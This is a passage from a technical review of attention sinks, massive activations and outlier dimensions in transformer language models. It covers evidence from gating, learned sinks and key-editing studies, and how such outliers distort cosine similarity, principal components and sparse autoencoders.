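A gate removes most sinks only if it can respond to the text and adjust heads separately. The shared gate is especially informative, because it reduced the largest value by 92% while nearly a third of heads kept a sink. Rizwan and colleagues describe a similar result from the original gating paper. In a model with 15 billion parameters, separate gates reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the mean largest activation from 1,053 to 94. A gate shared by all heads also made the activations smaller, but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.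 (These percentages are shares of attention, whereas the sink ratio is a share of heads.)

Adding a gate doesn't guarantee this result. In Rizwan and colleagues' own small models, a gate halved the largest activations, but first-token attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between training runs. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model. These gates stayed mostly open, so sinks were still useful to the heads.

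A gate also gives a subspace account more to explain, because it applies its own weights to the token's vector. A head's output can therefore change with directions that its query, key and value matrices ignore.

### Outlier dimensions in models without sinks

Outlier dimensions can remain in released models when massive activations and attention sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four models and averaged the attention maps and residual streams over all layers.

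| Model | Gate or learned sink | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate | Weaker | None prominent | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | Learned sink | None on real tokens | None | Yes |

The largest value in Qwen3-Next was only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 was still consistently larger than the others across tokens.

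The learned sink in GPT-OSS is an extra number $s$ in the softmax denominator:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{w_t}}{e^{s} + \sum_{t'} e^{w_{t'}}}.$$

A learned sink adds $e^s$ to the softmax denominator, and the softmax-1 that Kaul and colleagues tested fixes $s$ at zero. If $s$ is 10 and 1,000 tokens each have a score of 0, those tokens share about 4% of the attention, just as they would with an ordinary sink token whose score was 10. No token needs a massive activation for this. The learned sink removes the special token, but the remaining tokens' attention weights still depend on one another because they share a denominator.

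Similarly, according to McClendon and colleagues, the 2024 study of massive activations found that these activations did not form when the model had explicit, learnable biases in its attention.

The four released models differ in size, data and many design details, so the survey can't show that gates or learned sinks caused the differences. A controlled comparison by Qiu and colleagues is consistent with the survey. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with linear attention, which has no softmax. Massive activations disappeared and the largest value fell from 6,000 to 510, but the outlier dimensions remained. The final loss was slightly lower, at 1.933 against 1.964.

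Gating reduces the largest activation much more in some studies than in others. It cut the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200 in Sun and colleagues' models, but only from 6,000 to 2,800 in Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of what remained to outlier dimensions. Their learning rate, about 14 times higher than Sun and colleagues', could also contribute, since He and colleagues found larger outliers at higher learning rates.

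### Removing the coordinates from trained models

Training a model without massive activations shows what other solutions exist. Testing whether an existing sink depends on massive activations requires intervening in the trained model. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li Hengyu did this in three models by holding three coordinates with massive activations at zero or at their median for each layer, between all the blocks.

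| Model | Attention on first token, before | After | Loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The sink collapsed only in Llama, although all three models lost most of their ability to predict text. The same intervention on three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. Li concludes that Llama's sink depends on a narrow channel of massive activations, while GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, implement their sinks elsewhere.

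The intervention appears to have damaged Llama much more widely than Li's term "surgical" implies. Li uses the term because attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed. Entropy, a measure of how spread out attention is, rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, close to the average of about 3.88 for perfectly even attention in texts of 128 tokens. The first and current tokens received attention shares of 0.049 and 0.044, and even attention would give each about 0.04. On average, therefore, Llama's attention had become almost uniform. Its loss was 14.1, worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every vocabulary item the same probability.

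The sink clearly depends on the three coordinates, but so does almost everything else in this model. The test used only eight texts and three coordinates. A milder intervention, such as changing only the keys of the first token, would show more precisely how the sink depends on the three coordinates.

### A different sink circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to two features that Llama models lack. GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_i$ to the embedding of the token at position $i$, and its heads add learned biases to their queries and keys. With $q = W_Q x + b_Q$ and $k_t = W_K y_t + b_K$, the attention score is

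$$q^\top k_t = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K y_t + x^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K y_t + b_Q^\top b_K.$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source token, so softmax cancels them. The third term depends only on the source token, so a large third term raises that token's attention logit by the same amount for every token that receives information.

The first token gets by far the largest bonus. The first feed-forward block turns its position vector $p_1$ into a signal with extreme values at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, $b_Q^\top W_K$ has especially large weights at the same coordinates. The first position's key aligns with the query bias in most heads, while the keys for other positions tend to point away from the query bias.

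Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, mathematics and code. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, averaged over most of the model's layers.

| Intervention | Attention on first token | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
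| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the first two positions' signals after the first feed-forward block | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same place | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65.2% |
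| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

The sink depends on the processed position signal and hardly at all on the first word. Massive activations account for only part of the sink, since about two thirds of it remained when the keys were computed without the three coordinates, and half remained without any feed-forward blocks.

Li clamped the same three coordinates in GPT-2 and saw no drop in the sink. The two interventions affect normalisation differently, which may explain the disagreement. Zeroing key weights leaves each token's normalisation factor unchanged. Clamping the coordinates in the stream also removes their contribution to the factor, which can make the rest of the first token's vector several times as large after normalisation. Other parts of the position signal could then give the first token a bonus large enough to replace the one it lost. Neither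 study tests this explanation. The studies also used different texts and averaged over different layers.

Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also appear in models without query biases, without feed-forward blocks or without position vectors. No part of the GPT-2 circuit is therefore necessary for sinks in general, even though removing any one part from GPT-2 weakens its sink. How one model produces a sink is weak evidence of how another does, and a fix that disables one component may fail in other models.

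### The cost of Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh is the strongest evidence that transformers can do without both normalisation and massive activations, but studies disagree about how much it harms performance. Zhu and colleagues report that models using it match or outperform normalised models in most settings with little tuning. Sun and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, got similar results with language models. Qiu and colleagues found a large drop in performance.

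| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Stated training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Peak learning rate, normalised model | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Peak learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Result, normalised model | Perplexity 10.1 | Loss 1.964 |
| Result, Dynamic Tanh | Perplexity 10.0 | Loss 2.216 |
| Largest value, Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 73 |

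The losses in the last column differ by 0.252. Qiu and colleagues report a gap of 0.259, measured against their model with gated attention. Either gap corresponds to a perplexity almost 30% higher, an increase that would have raised Sun and colleagues' perplexity from 10.1 to about 13.

Learning rate is the most obvious difference between the two studies. Qiu and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh model quickly diverged at the rate they used for their normalised model. They tried four lower rates and only the lowest worked, so their comparison is between a normalised model and a Dynamic Tanh model trained at about a ninth of its rate. Sun and colleagues trained both models at a rate low enough for Dynamic Tanh to be stable. This did not unfairly disadvantage their normalised model, because its perplexity was 10.0 at twice that rate and 10.2 at four times that rate.

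Sun and colleagues' model was 3.5 times as large, so model size may also matter. Initial settings are another possible cause, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* used a special scaling of the embeddings to make its 1-billion-parameter model converge. A fair test would train the same model with both methods and tune the learning rate and embedding scale for each.

Qiu and colleagues also added gates to their Dynamic Tanh model. With gated attention, its loss was 0.084 above that of the corresponding normalised model, and adding a second gate after each Dynamic Tanh step reduced the gap to 0.018. They interpret this as evidence that models need some way to rescale their vectors. But the gated models also trained at four times the learning rate of the plain Dynamic Tanh model, so better rescaling and faster learning could both have contributed. The gated models came close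 to normal performance with no value above 53.

### Are massive activations an artefact?

Sun and colleagues call massive activations an artefact of Pre-Norm design because other designs suppress them without raising perplexity. Vemula disagrees because a large coordinate formed even in an answer stream kept separate from the working stream.

That coordinate was also more concentrated on the first token than the largest coordinate in a standard model. In the 290-million-parameter model, its magnitude on the first token was 3.36 times its average over all tokens, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. When Vemula made the penalty for writing to the answer stream six times as strong, this ratio rose to 4.69, and the same coordinate was the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Its size relative to the median coordinate fell slightly, from 7.0 to 6.3.

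The evidence is limited. Vemula trained each model only once. The 290-million-parameter models had a perplexity of about 56, while the 160-million-parameter models had a better perplexity of 41. He also didn't measure attention weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the large coordinate in the answer stream helped create a sink.

Even if the result holds in larger models, it is compatible with Sun and colleagues' account. Vemula's model still normalises the working stream before each block and uses softmax, so the conditions that Sun and colleagues blame for massive activations remain. Separating the streams gave the model no new way to reduce a head's output or produce a constant key. Designs that provide such a way, such as separate gates for each head or learned sinks, have much smaller activations.

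Vemula's comparison model with normalised queries and keys reached a similar perplexity, and its largest coordinate was only 0.13 times its average size on the first token. It is therefore reasonable to call the large values an "artefact", in the sense that they are one of several solutions that training can find. The word would be misleading for a model that has already learned this solution, as the damage to GPT-2, Pythia and Llama shows.

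## What does an attention sink do to a subspace account of a head?

Suppose a head gives two ordinary tokens attention scores of 3 and 1, and the text also contains a sink. The higher-scoring ordinary token gets about 4.7% of the attention if the sink's score is 6, and about 66.5% if the sink's score is 2. In both cases, it gets about 7.4 times as much as the other ordinary token, because the ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores ($e^{3-1} \approx 7.4$).

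A subspace account that explains the scores of 3 and 1 therefore predicts which token the head attends to more, but not how much attention that token gets. That amount also depends on the sink's score, which comes from the query's component along the sink-key direction. The keys of the ordinary tokens determine whether a researcher can study the head's preference separately from the amount of attention.

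### Preference and the amount read

| Sink's score | Share of the token with score 3 | Share of the token with score 1 | Share of the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sink | 88.1% | 11.9% | – |
| 2 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 0.6% | 94.6% |

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the general form. Let $a_s$ be the sink's share of attention and $m_t$ the message that the head copies from token $t$. If the sink's own message is negligible, the head's output is

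$$\sum_{t\neq s} a_t m_t = (1-a_s)\sum_{t\neq s}\tilde a_t\, m_t, \qquad \tilde a_t = \frac{a_t}{1-a_s}.$$

The weights $\tilde a_t$ are the ones softmax would produce if the sink weren't there. The factor $1-a_s$ works like a gate on the whole output, and Fu and colleagues show that it has the same form as the explicit gates in gated attention:

$$1-a_s = \sigma(L - w_s), \qquad L = \ln\sum_{t\neq s} e^{w_t},$$

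where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $w_s$ is the sink's score. In the example, $L$ is 3.13, so the gate is half open when the sink's score is also 3.13.

The amount read also depends on the ordinary tokens, through $L$. Suppose the text contains 98 more tokens, each with a score of 1. $L$ rises to 5.67, and with a sink score of 6 the gate opens from 5% to 42%, although none of the added tokens is a better match. The preferred token's own share falls from 4.7% to 2.9%. A longer text can therefore make a head write more to the residual stream while taking less from the token under study.

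### When the sink-key direction affects preference

Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along the sink-key direction, and let $q_\perp$ be the part of the query at right angles to it. The score of token $t$ is then

$$w_t = (q^\top u)(u^\top k_t) + q_\perp^\top k_t.$$

The sink's key lies entirely along $u$, so its score depends only on $q^\top u$. If the ordinary tokens' keys all have the same component along $u$, which may be zero, changing $q^\top u$ shifts all their scores by the same amount. The ratios between their attention weights then stay fixed.

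Suppose the sink's key has length 2 and the query's component along it rises from 1 to 3. The sink's score rises from 2 to 6, as in the opening example. If both ordinary keys have a component of −0.5 along $u$, their scores fall from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0, and the ratio of their attention weights is still 7.4. But if the preferred token's key has a component of −0.5 and the other's has 0.5, both scores end up at 2, so the same change that moves attention to the sink also removes the head's preference between the two tokens.

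(Shortening the whole query, as a larger normalisation factor does, always affects both, because it shrinks every score.)

### Sink signals that hardly affect the predicted words

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, gives evidence that sinks have their own channel in the residual stream. Cancedda ranked the directions of Llama-2's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. Signals in the weakest 5% of directions (256 in the 13-billion-parameter model), which Cancedda calls dark signals, have little direct effect on the predicted words.

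In Llama-2-13B, the feed-forward block in the fourth layer adds a very long vector to the beginning-of-sequence token, almost all of it in the dark directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers. In Llama-2-7B, the corresponding block is in the second layer, where Sun and colleagues found that the massive activation starts.

Cancedda used 405 English prompts to test what the dark directions do. Removing the dark part of every token's vector after an early layer sharply raised the loss. Cancedda then replaced each token's dark part with that of the token at the same position in another text. This changes every token except the first, whose vector is the same in every text, and the loss no longer rose sharply. Removing the dark part from the first token alone brought the sharp rise back.

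The swap disturbed the tokens that receive information as well as those that supply it. So whatever makes one token read more than another probably either lies outside the dark directions or hardly varies between texts. The dark directions contain what the sink contributes to the query-key match, but not necessarily what the query contributes.

Cancedda also kept the dark directions and removed the next-weakest 25% of the stream partway through Llama-2-13B, which raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 nats. Cancedda considers this a low loss for so large a deletion, but perplexity rose 31%, so the deleted directions contributed substantially to the model's predictions.

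Two signals that are orthogonal in the residual stream can still produce overlapping keys inside a head, because $W_K$ maps the stream's 5,120 dimensions to 128. Cancedda found signs of such overlap in Llama-2-13B, in tokens that attract attention from many later tokens (12,236 of the 404,748 combinations of token and layer examined, or about 3%). From about layer 13, these tokens had more of their length in dark directions than other tokens did, and their keys had larger dot products with the first token's key. Ordinary keys therefore seem to differ along the sink-key direction, although a dot product also grows with the length of a key.

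The experiments covered only the Llama-2 models, before any fine-tuning, and Cancedda notes that other models may produce sinks differently.

### Control signals

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the smallest signal that can account for a head's attention to a particular token. They search for a few earlier components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. The method needs a linear measure, so they replace softmax with "relative attention", the token's score minus the average score of the $n-1$ other tokens:

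$$c_s = w_s - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t\neq s} w_t.$$

On indirect object identification prompts, the method reveals "control signals", which produce the attention sinks. A conference poster for the paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, places these signals on the source token in GPT-2 and on the receiving token in Gemma-2 2B. In Gemma, then, a low-dimensional part of the receiving token's vector can set how much a head reads, as the split between preference and amount suggests. The GPT-2 result fits the circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues found, in which a query bias shared by every receiving token matches the first position's key.

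Relative attention can badly understate a sink's effect on other tokens, because it averages the sink's score with the scores of the other competing tokens. Suppose there are eleven tokens, one with a score of 3, nine with a score of 0, and a sink with a score of 6. The first token's relative attention is 3 minus the other tokens' average of 0.6, or 2.4, but its actual share is only 4.6% because the sink takes nearly all the rest. If the sink's score drops to 0, the first token's relative attention rises only to 3, but its share rises to 67%.

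In the follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the actual attention weight instead of the linear measure. They remove candidate signals one at a time, recompute the softmax over all source tokens, and stop when the weight falls below a threshold. They found that the linear measure had included many spurious components. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 links to 87 components and 215 links. Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction of $W_{QK}$.

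These results strengthen the case that a head's attention depends on very few directions at a time. But a token's attention weight depends on both how the head divides attention among the non-sink tokens and how much goes to the sink. A signal can pass the test by raising the chosen token's score or by lowering the sink's, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

Both methods also take their candidate directions from singular vectors. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, acknowledge that this practice had lacked a sound justification. They show that singular vectors align with features in a model whose features they can observe directly, and derive conditions under which to expect this alignment elsewhere.

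### Queries near the sink key

In a sink head, most tokens' queries should align with the sink's key. Fu and colleagues looked for this in released models by projecting queries and keys from texts of about 2,000 tokens onto two dimensions. In models with ordinary attention, the queries clustered near the first token's key, and the other tokens' keys were far from it. This pattern did not appear in models with a learned sink or gated attention.

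Fu and colleagues argue that this crowding makes the head less precise, especially in long texts. Queries can vary only within a narrow range of angles, so the scores of ordinary tokens differ less. They use this to explain why removing sinks improves performance on long texts.

The plots are better evidence that the ordinary keys are crowded together than that the crowding does harm. If all the ordinary keys move away from the sink's key by the same amount, the shift cancels out of every comparison between them. A narrow range of angles need not compress the scores either, because longer queries and keys can restore the differences, though less easily in models that normalise queries and keys. The plots also compare different released models, and they show only two of a head's dimensions, so they could miss a direction that separates ordinary tokens well.

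The crowding has a more definite effect on a subspace account, because when $q^\top u$ is large, even small differences between ordinary keys along $u$ produce sizeable differences in score. If $q^\top u$ is 10 and two keys differ by 0.2 along $u$, their scores differ by 2, as much as the whole preference in the opening example.

### Key editing in vision-language models

The direct way to test whether the sink-key direction affects other tokens is to edit those tokens' keys. Two groups did this in 2026 with vision-language models, where some image tokens also become sinks.

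Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten such models. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it received at least 100 times the average image token's attention and lay outside the object the question was about. Seven of the models had strong visual sinks. In the full-attention models among these seven, where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, the visual sinks' keys pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the language model's usual sink. The median cosine, measured after subtracting the average image key, was between 0.95 and 1.00.

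Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, edited ordinary image and question tokens as well. (Hui Zhu, the first author, is not the Zhu who introduced Dynamic Tanh.)

| Study | Edit | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Remove the sink-key direction from visual sinks' keys | Their share of image attention falls to zero | Removing a random direction changes nothing |
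| Zhang and colleagues | Give the sink's key to eight random image tokens | They get 91% to 97% of image attention | A random key of the same length gives them at most 9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Copy the sink's key to another token and block the original sink | Attention to that token rises substantially | Copying the sink's value has almost no effect |
| Zhu and colleagues | Enlarge a token's existing component along the sink-key direction | Attention rises if the component was positive and falls if it was negative | Random edits of the same size, at right angles to that direction, separate the two groups much less |

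(In one model, Pixtral, all the image keys were offset along the sink-key direction, so Zhang and colleagues moved the sinks' keys to the median instead of removing the direction.)

The controls show that an arbitrary edit of this size doesn't disturb attention in the same way. In these models, a token becomes a sink if its key lies along one particular direction. The last row of the table matters most for subspace accounts because it concerns tokens that aren't sinks. Their keys have positive or negative components along the sink-key direction, which affect how much attention each token gets.

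Zhu and colleagues then shrank the component in every visible key by a fraction $\beta$. This is equivalent to shrinking the query's component along $u$, which is how one would turn down the sink's score alone if the two parts were separable. It changes the ratio between tokens $i$ and $j$ by

$$\Delta\ln\frac{a_j}{a_i} = -\beta\,(q^\top u)\,(k_j-k_i)^\top u,$$

apart from a constant scale. In the earlier example where two tokens tied, removing the component completely ($\beta = 1$) would give the preferred token about 20 times as much attention as the other. An edit to the sink's key alone would leave their ratio unchanged.

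Shrinking the component raised average accuracy over nine visual benchmarks by 5.1 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and less than one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Zhu and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each model and benchmark on validation data. They counted unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong, so part of the gain could come from the models completing more answers. The gains show that the edit can help, but they measure only indirectly how much preferences changed.

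Zhang and colleagues found much smaller effects on answers when they moved only the visual sinks' keys to the median. In the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks, accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first predicted token barely changed. The freed attention went to the usual text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. They conclude that the visual sinks had "borrowed" this attention.

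Softmax would produce most of this transfer without any special relation between the two sinks. When one token's score falls, the attention it loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already have. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink began with 57% of the question's attention. If the visual sinks held 15% and lost it all, the text sink would end up with 67%, which is what Zhang and colleagues measured. The transfer explains why the answers survived. Because another sink took up the attention, the amount that heads read from ordinary tokens changed little.

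### Does key editing carry over to text?

Two studies give good reason to expect similar sink directions in text-only models. Zhang and colleagues compared two models with the same image encoder but different language models. Visual sinks received 2% of image attention with Qwen2.5 and 24% with Qwen3, so the language model strongly influences whether they form. Zhu and colleagues also edited question tokens, which are text.

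The size of the effect is much less certain. Image tokens enter the language model from a separate encoder, and their keys may vary more along the sink-key direction than those of words. A prompt with hundreds of image tokens also gives a head many similar keys, so small differences in score matter more. For text-only models, Cancedda's evidence on keys that resemble the first token's is correlational. Ran-Milo and colleagues edited key weights in GPT-2 and compared the result with random coordinates, but they measured attention to the sink, not the ratios between ordinary tokens.

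The missing test would change a query's component along the sink-key direction in a text-only model, keep everything else in the head fixed, and measure the ratio of attention between pairs of ordinary tokens. If their keys differed by 0.1 along that direction, raising the component by 2 would change the ratio by 22%, and a subspace account of preference would still be a fair approximation.

### Small sink values as a way to do nothing

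The calculations above treat the sink's own message as zero. In full, the head's output is

$$o = (1-a_s)\,\bar m + a_s\,m_s,$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the other tokens' messages, weighted by $\tilde a_t$, and $m_s$ is the sink's message. If $m_s$ is close to zero, a head with nothing useful to read can give the sink nearly all its attention and write almost nothing.

Cancedda found that in every head of Llama-2, the first token's message is much shorter than those of other tokens. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's values are near zero in several other models with ordinary attention, and that setting them to exactly zero hardly affected performance.

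A sink with a small value can still dominate the head's output when its share of the attention is high. In the opening example, the sink has 94.6% of the attention. If its message were one-tenth as long as $\bar m$, it would contribute 0.095 units to the output, while all the other tokens together would contribute 0.054. For the head to do nothing, the sink's message has to be small even compared with the other tokens' small combined contribution.

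Some sinks don't have small values. Most layers of Gemma-4 can attend only within a limited window of recent tokens, and the text sink often lies outside it. Zhang and colleagues found that a few image tokens then act as sinks instead. These tokens' values are of ordinary size and dominate the output of those layers' attention blocks, so treating them as inactive would be a mistake.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, question whether heads that attend mostly to a sink are redundant. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, audio and text. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.88 lowered accuracy on one test by 2.55%, while removing one with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.88%. They infer that sink values carry functional information. A simpler explanation, which an average would not show,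 is that a head that is nearly off for most tokens may still read heavily at the few positions where its output matters.

In another experiment, they set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero. The sink largely disappeared across layers, and accuracy on one video benchmark fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. In a second model, SALMONN2+, accuracy on another benchmark fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. They take these drops as evidence that the sink's key carries meaningful information. But removing a sink also makes every head that relied on it copy far more from ordinary tokens. Fu and colleagues removed the sink's message while keeping its share of attention, and saw little harm. These results suggest that the share of attention matters more than the message, although the two groups used different models and tasks.

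### Sinks that write a shared direction

*Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that sinks play a more active role, called "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and its value vector tags them by adding the same direction to each. Later layers can use the tag to find the tokens in the group. The proposal mainly concerns sinks other than the first token, such as punctuation marks. These sinks differ between prompts.

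As evidence for the three steps, *Attention Sinks* reports that in one head with two sinks, the attention outputs of later tokens form separate clusters according to the sink they attended to. The same clusters appear in the residual stream of deeper layers. The paper also reports that a simple classifier can recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true.

When two sinks have different value vectors and each takes most of some tokens' attention, the head's outputs almost inevitably form clusters. These clusters are also expected to persist in deeper layers, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs forward. A classifier shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it. The evidence still lacks an intervention showing that changing the tag alters what a later head retrieves.

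*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports an intervention of this kind in a toy task, where a small model has to pass information from one source token to all the others. Which token is the source depends on the content of the input. After training, both attention layers sent more than 90% of their attention to the source token on average. Redirecting that attention to other tokens raised the mean squared error to 0.59 when done in the first layer and to 2.27 when done in the second. A strong sink can therefore carry information that a network needs. But the task required this behaviour, so the experiment is little evidence of how often it happens in language models.

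In Llama-2, the first token's vector is the same in every text, so it can't carry such information. It can only add a constant direction, scaled by its share of attention. In principle, a later head could read from this direction how much attention an earlier head gave to the sink. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value as this kind of shared bias. They rotated the outputs of other tokens towards it and improved accuracy on three tests by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, which is consistent with a useful bias but too small to establish one.

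A tag means that the head writes something even when it reads no ordinary token. A later head may depend on that contribution, and an analysis that excludes the sink would wrongly conclude that the first head writes nothing.

### Do sink values oppose semantic drift?

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) argue that sinks actively suppress information. They measure how much each token's weighted message contributes in the direction of the final output:

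$$c_t = a_t\,\frac{\lVert m_t\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o, m_t).$$

The tokens' contributions to the head's output add up to one, and a negative contribution means that the token's message opposes the output. The paper reports that the first token's value vector points away from those of other tokens. In its account, a head collects many weak contributions from poorly matching tokens, and the sink cancels the resulting drift in meaning.

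Even a small opposing message from the sink can strengthen the gate considerably. Suppose the sink's message is −0.05 times $\bar m$. With the sink share of 94.6% from the opening example, the head's output falls from 5.4% of $\bar m$ to 0.6%. The output reaches zero at a share of about 95.2% and reverses direction above that. At those higher shares, a subspace account that included the gate but ignored the sink's message would get the sign of the output wrong.

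The convex relationship between the sink's share and the length of the output, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone point to, is weaker evidence than it appears, because the length of $(1-a_s)\bar m + a_s m_s$ is a convex function of $a_s$ for any fixed $\bar m$ and $m_s$. The opposing directions are the informative finding. The main removal tests, which used four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, show that contribution weights identify important tokens better than attention weights do. These tests leave the sinks in place by design, so they support the measure but don't test the claim about drift.

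A constant sink's message hardly changes from text to text, so it can cancel a component that most other messages share, but not a drift in meaning specific to one passage. A punctuation mark whose value depends on the preceding text could cancel some of that drift too, and would be harder to leave out of an explanation of the head.

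## How do outliers mislead the methods that look for subspaces?

Researchers look for subspaces by comparing vectors, finding the directions along which activations vary most, learning a dictionary of directions, and editing a direction to see what changes. Each method uses lengths or squared values, so a few huge coordinates can dominate its result.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have a similarity of 0. If both also have a third coordinate of 20, it becomes

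$$\frac{3\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 3 + 20\cdot 20}{\sqrt{410}\,\sqrt{410}} = \frac{400}{410} \approx 0.98.$$

With this third coordinate added, even the exact opposites (3, 1) and (−3, −1) would have a similarity of 0.95. If the shared coordinate makes up a fraction $s$ of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts have similarity $c_0$, the overall similarity is $s + (1-s)\,c_0$.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in the 768-coordinate versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens into the contributions of individual coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity was 0.885, and three coordinates supplied 97% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.981, and one coordinate supplied 99.6%. In Word2Vec, an older method with one fixed vector per word, no coordinate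 supplied more than about 3%.

A large coordinate with a constant value would raise all cosine similarities but mostly preserve their ranking. To test whether the dominant coordinates do more than this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and recomputed the similarities. The new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones when the researchers removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, and 23% when they removed three from GPT-2's last layer. Someone who used cosine similarity to find related tokens in these layers would mostly be comparing a few coordinates.

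Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that dominated similarity in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, and the models' predictions barely changed. They deleted each coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain and bias to zero. In GPT-2, this leaves the normalisation factor unchanged, so the test doesn't measure the coordinate's effect on scale.

Their most successful correction was standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In nearly all layers, the corrected similarities agreed better with human judgements of how similar words are. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates also vary a lot there.

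Standardisation gives every coordinate the same weight, but no attention head does. To compare what a head reads from two tokens, an analyst should normalise their vectors as the model does, multiply them by the head's key or value matrix, and compare the results.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the data vary most, called the first principal component. It then finds the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Subtracting the average removes a constant outlier dimension but not a massive activation, because only a few tokens have one.

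Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1, but one token in 128 also has a value of 1,000 at a particular coordinate. That adds a variance of

$$\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot\tfrac{127}{128}\cdot 1{,}000^2 \approx 7{,}750,$$

which is about 65% of the total. The first component would then lie almost exactly along this coordinate, although it only separates the tokens with a massive activation from the rest.

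*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, it held 5% in the embeddings, about 93% a few layers later, and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it never held more than about 5%. In GPT-2's middle layer, an analyst who kept enough components to cover 95% of the variance would keep only one and lose nearly everything that distinguishes ordinary tokens.

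The model still depends on that component. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value on every token with the overall average, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Using a separate average for each position left Llama's loss at 2.60, so the component carries little information in Llama beyond the token's position. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, so position doesn't determine the component in Qwen.

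### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each residual vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers treat the features as candidate one-dimensional subspaces. They commonly judge an SAE by how much variance it explains and rank its features by how much the model's loss rises when they delete each one.

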